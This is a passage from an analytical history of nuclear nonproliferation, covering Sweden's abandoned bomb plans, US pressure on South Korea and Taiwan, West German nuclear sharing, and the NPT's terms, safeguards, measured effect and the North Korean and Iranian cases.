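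Postponement suited both sides, because the scientists could keep preparing and the opponents could keep campaigning, but the opponents made better use of the time. A petition signed by 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders in 1958 grew into a national campaign, and trade unions, churches and temperance societies joined the opposition. In a 1957 poll, 40 per cent of Swedes supported a Swedish bomb and 36 per cent opposed it. By 1965, support had fallen to 17 per cent and opposition had risen to 69 per cent.

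The armed forces also lost enthusiasm. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, while the air force worried that a bomb would take money from its new fighter. In 1965 the Supreme Commander called the bomb a political matter and asked only for funds to continue research. The Institute requested 6 million kronor for the preparatory work he wanted. The government granted 3 million and restricted it to other defence studies. Parliament agreed in 1966.

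Jonter dates the practical end of the plans to that vote. When Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968, it confirmed a choice its politicians had already made. The Institute closed its plutonium work by 1972, and many of its weapons researchers went to work on disarmament.

### What the United States offered and withheld

The National Security Council's 1960 *Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Scandinavia* set out American policy towards a Swedish bomb. Officials were to offer Sweden modern weapons, or licences to make them, once NATO allies had had the first chance to buy. They were not to provide nuclear warheads and were to discourage Sweden from making its own. The Council expected that a Swedish programme without foreign designs and equipment would be slow and expensive and would take money from Sweden's existing forces, which it considered by far the most effective in Scandinavia.

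The same paper committed the United States to be ready to help Sweden, as part of a NATO or United Nations response, if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden. Jonter found no evidence that the Americans ever told the Swedish government about this commitment. Swedish commanders still seem to have noticed a change in the American attitude, and they concluded that the American nuclear umbrella now covered their country. That made it easier for them, and for the Conservatives, to give up on a Swedish bomb.

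American uranium did more damage to the plan itself. In the late 1950s the United States cut the price of enriched uranium for buyers who accepted inspections and agreed not to use it for weapons. Swedish engineers had planned to run the Marviken reactor on natural uranium, but by the early 1960s American fuel was much cheaper. If Marviken used American fuel, the military could not have the plutonium the reactor produced. Swedish officers considered switching to Swedish uranium later, but they expected the switch to be slow, expensive and too conspicuous to hide from the Americans.

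Ågesta's American heavy water also came with conditions. Using it for weapons would have broken the spirit of a 1956 agreement between Sweden and the United States, so the plan to make weapons plutonium there required replacing 26 tons of it. The reactor might have produced enough plutonium for two bombs a year if its operators had changed the fuel twice as often as a power station normally would. The frequent changes were needed because weapons plutonium must contain very little plutonium-240, which builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor.

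It is less certain that the Americans set the price with Sweden in mind. In January 1963 Jan Rydberg, a chemist at the Institute, asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether they had. Seaborg denied any political motive but added that his government viewed a Swedish bomb extremely negatively. Jonter left the question open in 2001, but in 2019 he wrote that the United States had lowered the price to limit the spread of weapons. Whatever the motive, the low price ended the link that Ljunggren had proposed. From about 1965 the power programme went ahead without regard to the military, and a bomb would have needed its own reactor.

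### Which explanations fit Sweden

Demand-side theories of proliferation try to explain why a government would want the bomb. In 1996 the American political scientist Scott Sagan sorted the answers into three models. In the security model, states build the bomb to counter a threat they cannot meet in any other way. In the domestic politics model, they build it because it serves groups inside the country, such as an air force, a nuclear laboratory or a political party. In the norms model, the choice depends on what leaders think a modern and respectable state should own.

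The security model explains Swedlund's argument in 1954. It explains less easily why Sweden stopped in 1966, when the Soviet Union was still across the Baltic and better armed than before. Two beliefs about security had changed, however. Swedish officers now counted on American help, and Erlander told Undén in 1961 that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable. But Erlander's doubts began as early as 1957, when the quarrel in his party was already serious, so it is hard to know how far the strategic argument persuaded him and how far it gave him a respectable way out of the quarrel.

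Domestic politics is the explanation that best fits the record. A split among the Social Democrats delayed the decision, and during the delay the public turned against the bomb and the armed services quarrelled over money. Jonter concludes more generally that building a bomb takes long enough for opponents in an open democracy to organise. France does not fit this pattern easily, since it was also a democracy and tested a bomb in 1960. The French government had already committed itself, whereas Erlander avoided a commitment for as long as he could.

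There is also good evidence that norms played a part. Sweden proposed a pause in nuclear testing at the United Nations in January 1957, and from 1962 the diplomat Alva Myrdal made the country a leading voice in the disarmament talks at Geneva. But Swedish officials were still planning 100 bombs when she began, so Sweden's role in disarmament probably did more to rule out building the bomb than to start the move away from it.

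Etel Solingen argues that governments whose support depends on foreign trade and investment tend to avoid the bomb because it would put both at risk. Sweden seems to fit this theory because it relied on exports, but the dependence that mattered was on American reactor fuel and missiles. The National Security Council estimated that exports made up 20 to 25 per cent of national product in each Scandinavian country and that about two thirds of them went to Western Europe. However, Jonter does not give fear for export markets as a reason for the Swedish decision, and the declassified text of the Council's paper proposes no trade penalties.

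Jacques Hymans expects a determined push for the bomb from leaders who both fear a particular enemy and believe their nation is at least its equal, and he thinks such leaders are rare. Erlander does not seem to have been one, which would help to explain why he never ordered a bomb built, though not why he favoured having one for years. In later work Hymans argues that many programmes fail because rulers interfere with their scientists. That does not describe Sweden, where the date for the first bomb slipped from 1966 to 1972 mainly because the military had tied its plans to a nuclear power programme that was running late.

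### Counting the states that stopped

The number of states that followed Sweden's path depends on the definition of a weapons programme. Jonter uses the political scientist Stephen Meyer's definition, under which a state has a programme only when it can make bombs and its leaders have decided to make them, at an average of at least one a year for several years. By that definition, Sweden never had a programme to abandon.

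In 1982, 35 countries could have started such a programme. Jonter thinks Sweden reached this point in 1955, two years before the date Meyer gives. Jonter also names ten countries that became fairly advanced and still did not build the bomb: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Pelopidas's count of 28 states that gave up uses a looser standard, since it includes any state whose nuclear work might have led to a bomb. It is a fair measure of how often governments kept the option open and then gave it up, but it would be misleading as a count of bomb projects stopped halfway.

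Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) compared many countries statistically, separating states that explored the nuclear option from those that pursued it and those that acquired the bomb. They found that states were more likely to move towards the bomb if they were economically developed, faced military threats, lacked a great power's protection and had few ties to the world economy. In another statistical study of many countries, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) found that security concerns and technical capability helped to explain which states started programmes, while security concerns, economic capacity and domestic politics helped to explain which ended up with weapons.

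Both studies support the view that demand matters, but neither finds that only demand matters. Sweden was rich, technically advanced, close to a dangerous neighbour and without a formal security guarantee. Only its foreign trade clearly favoured restraint. Anyone who scored countries on these factors in 1960 might well have put Sweden near the top, as the forecasters did. So few states have acquired the bomb that a handful of cases can decide the statistical results, and a model can fit those cases closely but still predict the next one poorly.

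Sweden could give up the bomb because it could get most of its benefits in other ways. It got reactors and cheap fuel, American missiles and a strong air force, and its work on disarmament earned it more goodwill abroad than 100 tactical weapons were likely to. Its officers also believed, rightly as far as American plans went, that they would not have to face a Soviet attack alone. If the Americans had refused to sell the missiles, or if Swedish commanders had expected no help, the bomb would have been much harder to turn down.

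## South Korea and Taiwan: allies protected and pressed

South Korea and Taiwan had defence treaties with the United States, signed in 1953 and 1954, and American troops on their soil, whereas Swedish officers had counted on American help that nobody had promised them. Both allies still started nuclear weapons programmes when they began to doubt that the United States would defend them. The United States got both to stop, but South Korea's programme ended about seven years after the Americans first suspected it, and Taiwan's more than twenty years after.

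### South Korea's doubts

In January 1968 North Korean commandos attacked the Blue House, the president's residence in Seoul, and within days North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo*. In 1969 it shot down an American reconnaissance plane, and President Nixon did not respond with military action. Early in 1970 his administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea, over the objections of the country's ruler, General Park Chung-hee. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) reports that the historian Se Young Jang, who interviewed former officials, considers that decision a major catalyst for Park's interest in the bomb. Nixon's opening to China in 1971, about which he did not consult Seoul, made matters worse.

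*Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) traces the programme through a CIA report from June 1978. One physicist and an explosives technician had worked on a weapon design since 1972. Park authorised a proper effort in December 1974, and by 1975 it had become Project 890, with separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. About 50 people worked on the nuclear warhead, and the CIA thought they quarrelled, lacked competence and made little progress. The missile team had more than 250 people, rebuilding an American air-defence missile to hit targets up to 350 kilometres away.

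South Korea had no plutonium, so it tried to buy foreign equipment to produce it. It sought a Canadian research reactor of the type that had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test, but Canada suspended the talks. A deal for a Belgian facility that could have separated enough plutonium for about one bomb a year fell through after the United States and Canada used their leverage over the financing of South Korea's power reactors. That left a pilot reprocessing plant from France, which South Korean officials called a training laboratory. In October 1975 Robert Ingersoll, the American deputy secretary of state, told the South Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. The ambassador conceded that Ingersoll's point was "devastating".

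American officials had first heard of the programme through conversations. In July 1974 the American embassy reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior defence planners in Seoul wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons. By that autumn American officials had learned of the French negotiations. They had also learned that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered his scientists to build bombs by 1977. A French diplomat then confirmed the deal to an American official. In January 1975 the intelligence agencies concluded that a programme was under way and could produce weapons and missiles within ten years. Park's purchases exposed the programme because he depended on suppliers who were also talking to the Americans.

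### The French plant

Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, hesitated to press a nervous ally. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, the two National Security Council staff members laid out an approach for him. The embassy would ask Seoul to drop the plant and point out that it could lose an American government loan for Kori-2, its second American-built power reactor. In return, the United States would support a South Korean share in some future reprocessing plant for all of East Asia. Even if Washington stopped the plant, they wrote, South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a bomb would remain, because it wanted long-term nuclear guarantees that the United States could not provide.

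Kissinger agreed to the approach once France and Canada had accepted the American view. France had said it would not object to a cancellation if the manufacturer, Saint-Gobain, got its costs back. Seoul still refused, in September 1975 and again on 23 October. Its officials complained that Japan was buying a much larger plant from France without having ratified the NPT, which South Korea had done that April. The Americans replied that Japan did not border North Korea.

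In *Korean Reprocessing*, an action memo to Kissinger, Habib and Lord (1975) then proposed a tougher approach. The United States would threaten to withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in reactor credits, and it would refuse to let South Korea reprocess American fuel. They suspected that Seoul was partly bluffing and that it expected Washington to back down. But they ruled out any threat to the "political and security relationship" and any breach of existing fuel contracts.

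Kissinger approved the tougher line on 2 December. Soon afterwards a South Korean vice minister asked for details of the civilian help on offer. In the State Department telegram *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), dated 19 December, Kissinger warned that the request might be a way to stall. He said Seoul had to give up the reprocessing plant before the two governments could discuss projects such as a commercial fuel factory. If Seoul refused, the ambassador was to take the matter to Park himself.

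Park ended the French negotiations in January 1976. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon 2008) describes South Korean foreign ministry papers that also date his retreat to early 1976. *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* (History News Network) reports that Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow". Park suspended Project 890 that December.

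Accounts differ on how far the Americans went. Hayes and Moon say they threatened to rupture the alliance, and CNAS says they threatened to reconsider their security commitments, yet the November memo had ruled out such a threat. The records of some of the most important meetings that winter were still closed when Burr wrote, so officials may have said more in person than the memo allowed. Park's officials did come to believe that the alliance was at stake, and Hayes and Moon say this argument turned several of them against the programme.

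The Americans also tried to reassure Park. In August 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told him that the two armies could defeat a North Korean attack without nuclear weapons. A year later, after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans in a dispute over a poplar tree at the border, the United States sent warships and daily flights of B-52 bombers while its soldiers cut the tree down. Hayes and Moon think such shows of force were the main reason Park backed off. That may be true of Project 890, but he had given up the French plant seven months before the tree incident.

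Carter's policy further tested how much the guarantee mattered. Within a week of taking office in January 1977, he ordered plans to withdraw American nuclear weapons and ground troops from South Korea. South Korean newspapers began to discuss a national bomb, and in September the missile engineers got permission to resume work. In June 1978 the CIA still found no sign of warhead design, and judged that Seoul's future choices would depend above all on how reliable the American commitment looked and how imminent the threat from the North seemed. Carter dropped the withdrawal in 1979, after about 1,500 troops had left. General Chun Doo-hwan, who took power after Park's assassination, wanted the Reagan administration's recognition and scrapped what was left of the programme in 1981.

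### Taiwan

Taiwan's programme began with China's first nuclear test in 1964. Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History* cites a CIA estimate that directly linked the test to the founding of the Chungshan Institute, the military laboratory that ran the programme. In 1967 the Defence Ministry proposed acquiring the means to produce plutonium for weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* says that Ta-you Wu, a physicist who advised President Chiang Kai-shek, opposed the plan and played a key part in stopping it. Taiwan still bought a heavy-water research reactor from Canada, which gave it a possible source of plutonium.

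In 1974 the CIA concluded that Taiwan ran its nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device after about five years (Taipei Times, 1999). IAEA inspectors then discovered attempts to produce weapons material. On 14 September 1976 the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, pledged that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel, but in 1977 inspectors caught Taiwan trying to use spent fuel outside the reactor, in violation of safeguards (The Diplomat, *Declassified*, 2016). *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) notes that Taiwan resisted Washington despite depending on it, and left it unsure of Taiwan's intentions.

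The United States sought permission to ship Taiwan's irradiated fuel to America, and its scientists worked with Taiwanese scientists on permitted research, which let the Americans see what they were doing. Meanwhile, the American promise of protection weakened when the United States recognised the government in Beijing in January 1979 and let its defence treaty with Taiwan lapse a year later, though it went on selling Taiwan arms. In the late 1980s Taiwan again tried to build a secret plant to separate plutonium.

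Taiwan already had its reactor by then, so there was less foreign purchasing to reveal its programme, and Washington relied on an informant, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the Chungshan Institute's nuclear energy research centre. Chang says in the Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* that the CIA contacted him in 1982 and met him every two or three months, mostly to discuss what the programme was buying. He told the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis* that he agreed to help mainly because the CIA tried to assure him of his safety.

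The CIA took Chang and his family to the United States in January 1988. Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, died the same month, and according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, the Reagan administration used the moment to press his successor, Lee Teng-hui. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported on 24 March that Taiwan had stopped building the secret plant and shut down a reactor. This was the research reactor from Canada, though the newspaper called it Taiwan's largest civilian reactor.

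### West Germany

In 1954 West Germany promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, as part of the settlement that let it join NATO. The promise left open whether it might share another country's weapons. President Kennedy wanted a multilateral force of 25 ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with crews from several NATO countries and an American veto over firing. Few allies wanted to pay for it, the Soviet Union objected strongly, and President Johnson let it drop at the end of 1964.

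NATO adopted a cheaper arrangement. American warheads stayed in West Germany under American guard, and in a war West German aircraft would carry some of them if the American president released them. From 1966 a Nuclear Planning Group gave West German ministers a regular say in how NATO planned to use the weapons. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969. Consultation, a role in delivering the weapons and a large American garrison had made a national bomb less useful to it and given it more to lose from a quarrel with Washington.

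### Why the bargain can work

The logic fits into one inequality. Let *B* be what a bomb would be worth to a state with no protector, and let *g* be the share of that value, between 0 and 1, that an ally's promise already supplies. Let *c* be the cost of the programme, *p* the chance that the ally finds out and punishes it, and *D* the value of what the ally would take away. The bomb is worth building only if

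(1 − *g*)*B* > *c* + *pD*

A believable guarantee raises *g*, which shrinks the left side, while dependence on the ally raises *D*, which increases the right side. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Alexandre Debs argue that a state will want the bomb only if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers.

The inequality also shows why threatening to abandon an ally is awkward. If the protector carries out the threat, *g* falls and the ally has more reason to build, so the ally may doubt that the protector would do it. A government that expects to be abandoned anyway also has less to lose. Threatening to withdraw a reactor loan is a better threat, because losing the loan would have hurt South Korea without making it easier to invade. This may be why Habib and Lord targeted the loan and not the alliance.

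Bleek and Lorber's statistical study *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) compared many countries and included a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It found that guarantees significantly reduce a state's tendency to seek the bomb. But great powers do not give guarantees at random. The statistics will understate the effect if great powers mostly protect states in danger, which also have the strongest reasons to want a bomb, and overstate it if they mostly protect states that had little interest in one. Phillips's statistical thesis, *Securing guarantees*, adds that a nuclear programme can itself bring a stronger commitment from a great power. CNAS cites Italy and Japan as states that used their nuclear work partly as a bargaining chip. In such cases the state received the guarantee in return for stopping, so a study that treats the guarantee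 as given in advance will have the order of events wrong.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) examines a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and the South Korean and Taiwanese cases. It finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have failed to halt existing programmes but have deterred other states from starting them. Governments that depend on the United States foresee the penalty and hold back, so the ones that go ahead and are punished are those that care least about it. Sanctions therefore appear to hardly work if judged only by the cases where the United States imposed them.

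Nicholas Miller of Brown University finds that nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. The timing is weak evidence that the threat of sanctions caused the decline, because exporters tightened their rules and many more states joined the NPT in the same years. Miller's better evidence is that the states most dependent on the United States were the most likely to abstain. But the United States also protects many of these states, so it is hard to say how much of their restraint comes from fear of sanctions and how much from US protection. South Korea and Taiwan do not settle this, since Washington both pressured and protected them. Reviewers have mostly accepted Miller's argument about sanctions. Julia MacDonald called it convincing in an ISSF roundtable on his later book.

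### Allies who built, and partners Washington tolerated

Britain decided to build a bomb in 1947, shortly after Congress had ended wartime atomic cooperation and two years before NATO existed. It tested one in 1952, after it had gained NATO's guarantee, and kept its weapons. France tested in 1960, while it was a full member of NATO and hosted American troops. President Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. Both countries could pay for their own programmes, and the United States needed their help against the Soviet Union too much to threaten them seriously. From 1958 it helped Britain with its weapons. In terms of the inequality, *g* was never 1 and *pD* was small.

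Israel and Pakistan were poorer and depended more on outside help, but CNAS notes that other priorities limited the United States' willingness to coerce them. Throughout the 1980s the Carter and Reagan administrations waived sanctions on Pakistan because they needed its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. They gave it economic and military aid and asked for little beyond a promise not to test, although they knew its nuclear programme was advancing.

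In the 1970s, Blue House staff compared South Korea with Israel, the first of these exceptions, which was receiving American military aid despite suspicions about its nuclear work. They concluded that Washington would eventually tolerate a South Korean bomb too. Their guess was reasonable but wrong. Each exception lowers *p* for the next ally that considers building a bomb.

### Doubts about the guarantee today

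The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) cites a survey in which nearly 77 per cent of South Koreans saw a need for a national nuclear weapons programme. During the 2024 American election campaign, Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program* put support at 60 to 70 per cent and attributed it to North Korea's weapons and to fear that Donald Trump would withdraw troops. It found no sign that the government was considering a bomb. Survey respondents did not have to weigh the loss of trade or the alliance, so these figures are a better guide to trust in the United States than to what Seoul will do.

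In 2020 CNAS identified South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as countries that could develop nuclear weapons within 10 to 20 years. South Korea is less vulnerable to American threats to withhold loans than it was in 1975, because it now exports reactors and trades far more with China than with the United States. But it still depends on foreign uranium and enrichment for its nuclear plants, which supply about 30 per cent of its electricity. CNAS expected that competition with China might make Washington reluctant to press an ally. It saw this already happening with Saudi Arabia, where the United States raised little objection to missile work done with Chinese help.

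The United States has since moved toward allowing South Korea to reprocess spent fuel, which the Ford administration spent 1975 trying to prevent. In November 2025 the two governments announced that Washington would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Washington also approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines, a plan that CNAS had warned Seoul might use to justify enriching its own uranium. Circumstances have changed since 1975, as South Korea has been in the NPT for half a century and the IAEA certified in 2008 that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use. But enrichment and reprocessing facilities would shorten the time Seoul needed to build a bomb if it decided to, and would leave Washington with less that it could threaten to withhold.

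Alliances with the United States kept South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany from building nuclear weapons as long as each believed the United States would probably defend it and each needed something the United States could take away. The United States also had to care enough about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to use that leverage, which it did with South Korea and Taiwan but not with Pakistan.

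## The Nonproliferation Treaty and its measured effect

The United States could pressure South Korea and Taiwan because both depended on it. It had much less influence over neutral states and almost none over the Soviet Union's allies. A universal rule required Soviet agreement, and by the mid-1960s the Soviet government wanted one too, mainly to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

### How two rivals came to write it

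At the United Nations in 1958, Ireland proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1961. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, and the Americans and the Soviets each put forward a draft. They disagreed mainly about NATO. The Soviet draft would have ruled out any West German share in nuclear weapons, while the American draft left room for a joint force like the one Kennedy had wanted.

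After the joint force was effectively abandoned, the two sides agreed in late 1966 on wording that barred nuclear states from transferring the weapons, or control over them, to anyone. The Americans read this as permitting their existing arrangement in West Germany, and the Soviet government did not challenge that reading at the time. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts with the article on inspection left blank, because West Germany and its partners in Euratom, the European nuclear agency, did not want the IAEA to take over from Euratom's inspectors. The complete text followed in January 1968.

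The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Nonproliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968 (Defense One, *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal*, 2015). It took effect in March 1970, and 57 states had joined by the end of that year, according to Squassoni's *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021). France and China did not join until 1992. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence because several states with active weapons programmes had declined to join.

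### What the treaty requires

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had tested its first bomb only about two years before the cut-off. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so India, Israel and Pakistan would have to give up their weapons to join. The EU holds that North Korea "cannot and will never" have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

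Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or to help a non-nuclear state make them. Article II forbids the non-nuclear members to receive or make them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", because an explosive built to dig a canal would also work as a bomb. Under Article III, non-nuclear members must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, and no member may export nuclear material, or the equipment to produce it, unless the material is under safeguards.

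Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, with no deadline. The Americans and Soviets included it because non-nuclear states insisted on something in return. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council but does not need their permission. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

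Inspectors check the precise promise made by the non-nuclear states, while the nuclear states' promise is vague and unverified. The non-nuclear states' obligations still have a large gap, because the treaty sets no limit on how far a member may enrich uranium under safeguards.

### What inspectors check

Safeguards rest on bookkeeping. For each plant, inspectors compare the books with what they can measure:

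material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The measured gap in a state's nuclear material accounts is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has an error. The IAEA worries when the gap, or the uncertainty about it, approaches a "significant quantity", its estimate of what a state would need for a first bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

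Accounting for nuclear material is easy at most power reactors, where the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder where workers handle the material as a liquid or powder. In a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and visits to check whether anyone has moved material between measurements.

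Mark Hibbs writes in Squassoni's collection that the IAEA applies safeguards to more than 200 light-water reactors, the most common type. The agency has never concluded that anyone diverted plutonium from a safeguarded power reactor to make an explosive. That is a good record, but it covers only plants that states have declared.

Iraq showed that the inspection record was a poor guide to undeclared activity. It had ratified the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its reactor site at Tuwaitha and consistently accounted for the declared fuel. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment elsewhere and in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which inspectors had no routine right to enter because the buildings held no declared material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to seize the safeguarded reactor fuel to make a bomb quickly. Inspectors uncovered the programme only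 after Iraq lost the 1991 war and the Security Council gave them far wider powers.

The IAEA responded by asking states for more information, and asking for it earlier. A revised rule, known as modified Code 3.1, requires a state to report a new plant when it decides to build one, where the old rule required a report no later than six months before nuclear material arrived. The Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states to declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. It also gives inspectors short-notice access to places outside the declared plants, where they can take swabs to look for traces of uranium or plutonium.

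The new rules soon had some effect. When South Korea's protocol came into force in 2004, its government disclosed that scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium four years earlier. But the protocol is voluntary, and Robichaud counts 140 states that have accepted it. He thinks a careful and patient enough cheater would still probably succeed.

### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

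Most members of the treaty never built a bomb, but many would not have built one anyway. Sweden signed two years after its parliament effectively ended its weapons plans. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling its bombs, and Argentina and Brazil joined later in the 1990s, after giving up their nuclear ambitions.

The problem can be written as a sum. Let *m* be the share of members that seek a bomb and *n* the share of non-members that do. Let *m*₀ be the share of those same members that would have sought one if there had been no treaty. Then

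*m* − *n* = (*m* − *m*₀) + (*m*₀ − *n*)

The first bracket is the treaty's effect on its members. The second is how much members and non-members would have differed without the treaty. Suppose that 5 per cent of the states that joined would have sought a bomb with or without the treaty, and that 30 per cent of the states that stayed out sought one. The treaty would have had no effect on its members, but the rate among them would still be 25 percentage points lower than among non-members.

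In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu use each state's record on other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to accept such commitments, which lets them account for the kind of state that tends to sign. After this adjustment, ratification was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a post from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the two mechanisms they propose. The treaty spreads information about what other states are doing, which worsens the consequences of cheating, and it affects domestic politics, presumably by giving opponents of a bomb a legal promise to hold their government to.

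This is better than a raw comparison, but a government's general willingness to sign treaties is an imperfect guide to whether it wants a bomb. India has joined many treaties but refused to sign the NPT because it objected to the cut-off date and wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. Its record on other agreements would not reveal that.

Selection could also hide some of the treaty's effect. South Korea ratified in April 1975, under pressure from its allies and suppliers, while its engineers were working on Project 890. Iraq, Libya and North Korea also joined, and all three ran secret programmes. If outsiders pushed some of the most suspect governments into the treaty, a study that treats members as willing signatories may underestimate how much they wanted the bomb. Comparing members with non-members also misses any benefit that both groups share. If Japan's membership made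 a bomb less attractive to its neighbours, it would have affected neighbours outside the treaty too.

Another CSIS post, *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, refers to 13 quantitative studies of the link between the treaty and proliferation and notes that their results vary. Its title raises the possibility that the question is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that the available data could never isolate the treaty's effect. There are good reasons to think so, since few states have ever started a weapons programme and almost every state is now a member. Apart from North Korea, the only states outside the treaty are India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, and the first three stayed out largely because they wanted the bomb or already had it.

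Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the treaty was collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union to stop other states, including their own allies, from getting the bomb. Each superpower gained when the other restrained its allies, but restraining its own had drawbacks, and each would have been tempted to make exceptions. A common rule with inspections made it easier to trade one side's restraint for the other's. This account fits the bargaining over West Germany well but the years since 1991 less well, because the Soviet Union no longer exists and the treaty has gained members since.

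If Coe and Vaynman are right, signing the treaty mattered less than the American and Soviet pressure behind it, and statistical estimates of the treaty's effect may partly reflect that pressure. The treaty probably still made the pressure easier to apply. Officials could accuse Iraq or North Korea of breaking a promise, but they could only object to Israel's program, because Israel never signed.

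The record of states that cheated is stronger evidence for the treaty. According to CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. A member that wanted a bomb had to leave the treaty or work in secret, and secrecy slowed the work.

### North Korea left

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times and had more than it admitted. When the IAEA demanded access to two sites that might have settled the matter, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

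North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but suspended the notice a day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two light-water reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, claiming that it had to give only one more day's notice because the rest had already run in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

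The treaty's members have never agreed whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, and the United Nations still counts it among the 191 parties. Inspectors detected the cheating even though North Korea had every reason to conceal it, but there was no effective response. North Korea had no American alliance to lose, little trade to cut off, and artillery within range of Seoul, and China was unwilling to let the North Korean government collapse.

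### Iran stayed in

Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 and has never left. In 2002 an exile group exposed an enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from 2021 Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent, well beyond what its power plant needed and close to weapons grade.

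The treaty does not ban enrichment to 60 per cent. Iran's breaches concerned what it had failed to declare or explain, chiefly uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared sites. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003. Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful.

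On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. The same day Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing that day, the United States joined in, and the visit never took place. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three plants known to be operating.

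The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day the bombing began. This stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran has verified the stock since.

Britain, France and Germany then used a clause in the 2015 agreement to bring back the UN sanctions, which returned in late September 2025. Russia and China reject the move as invalid, while the UK government (2026) refers to the "reimposed" Security Council resolutions. Some inspections resumed, and in November 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had visited many of the sites that had not been bombed.

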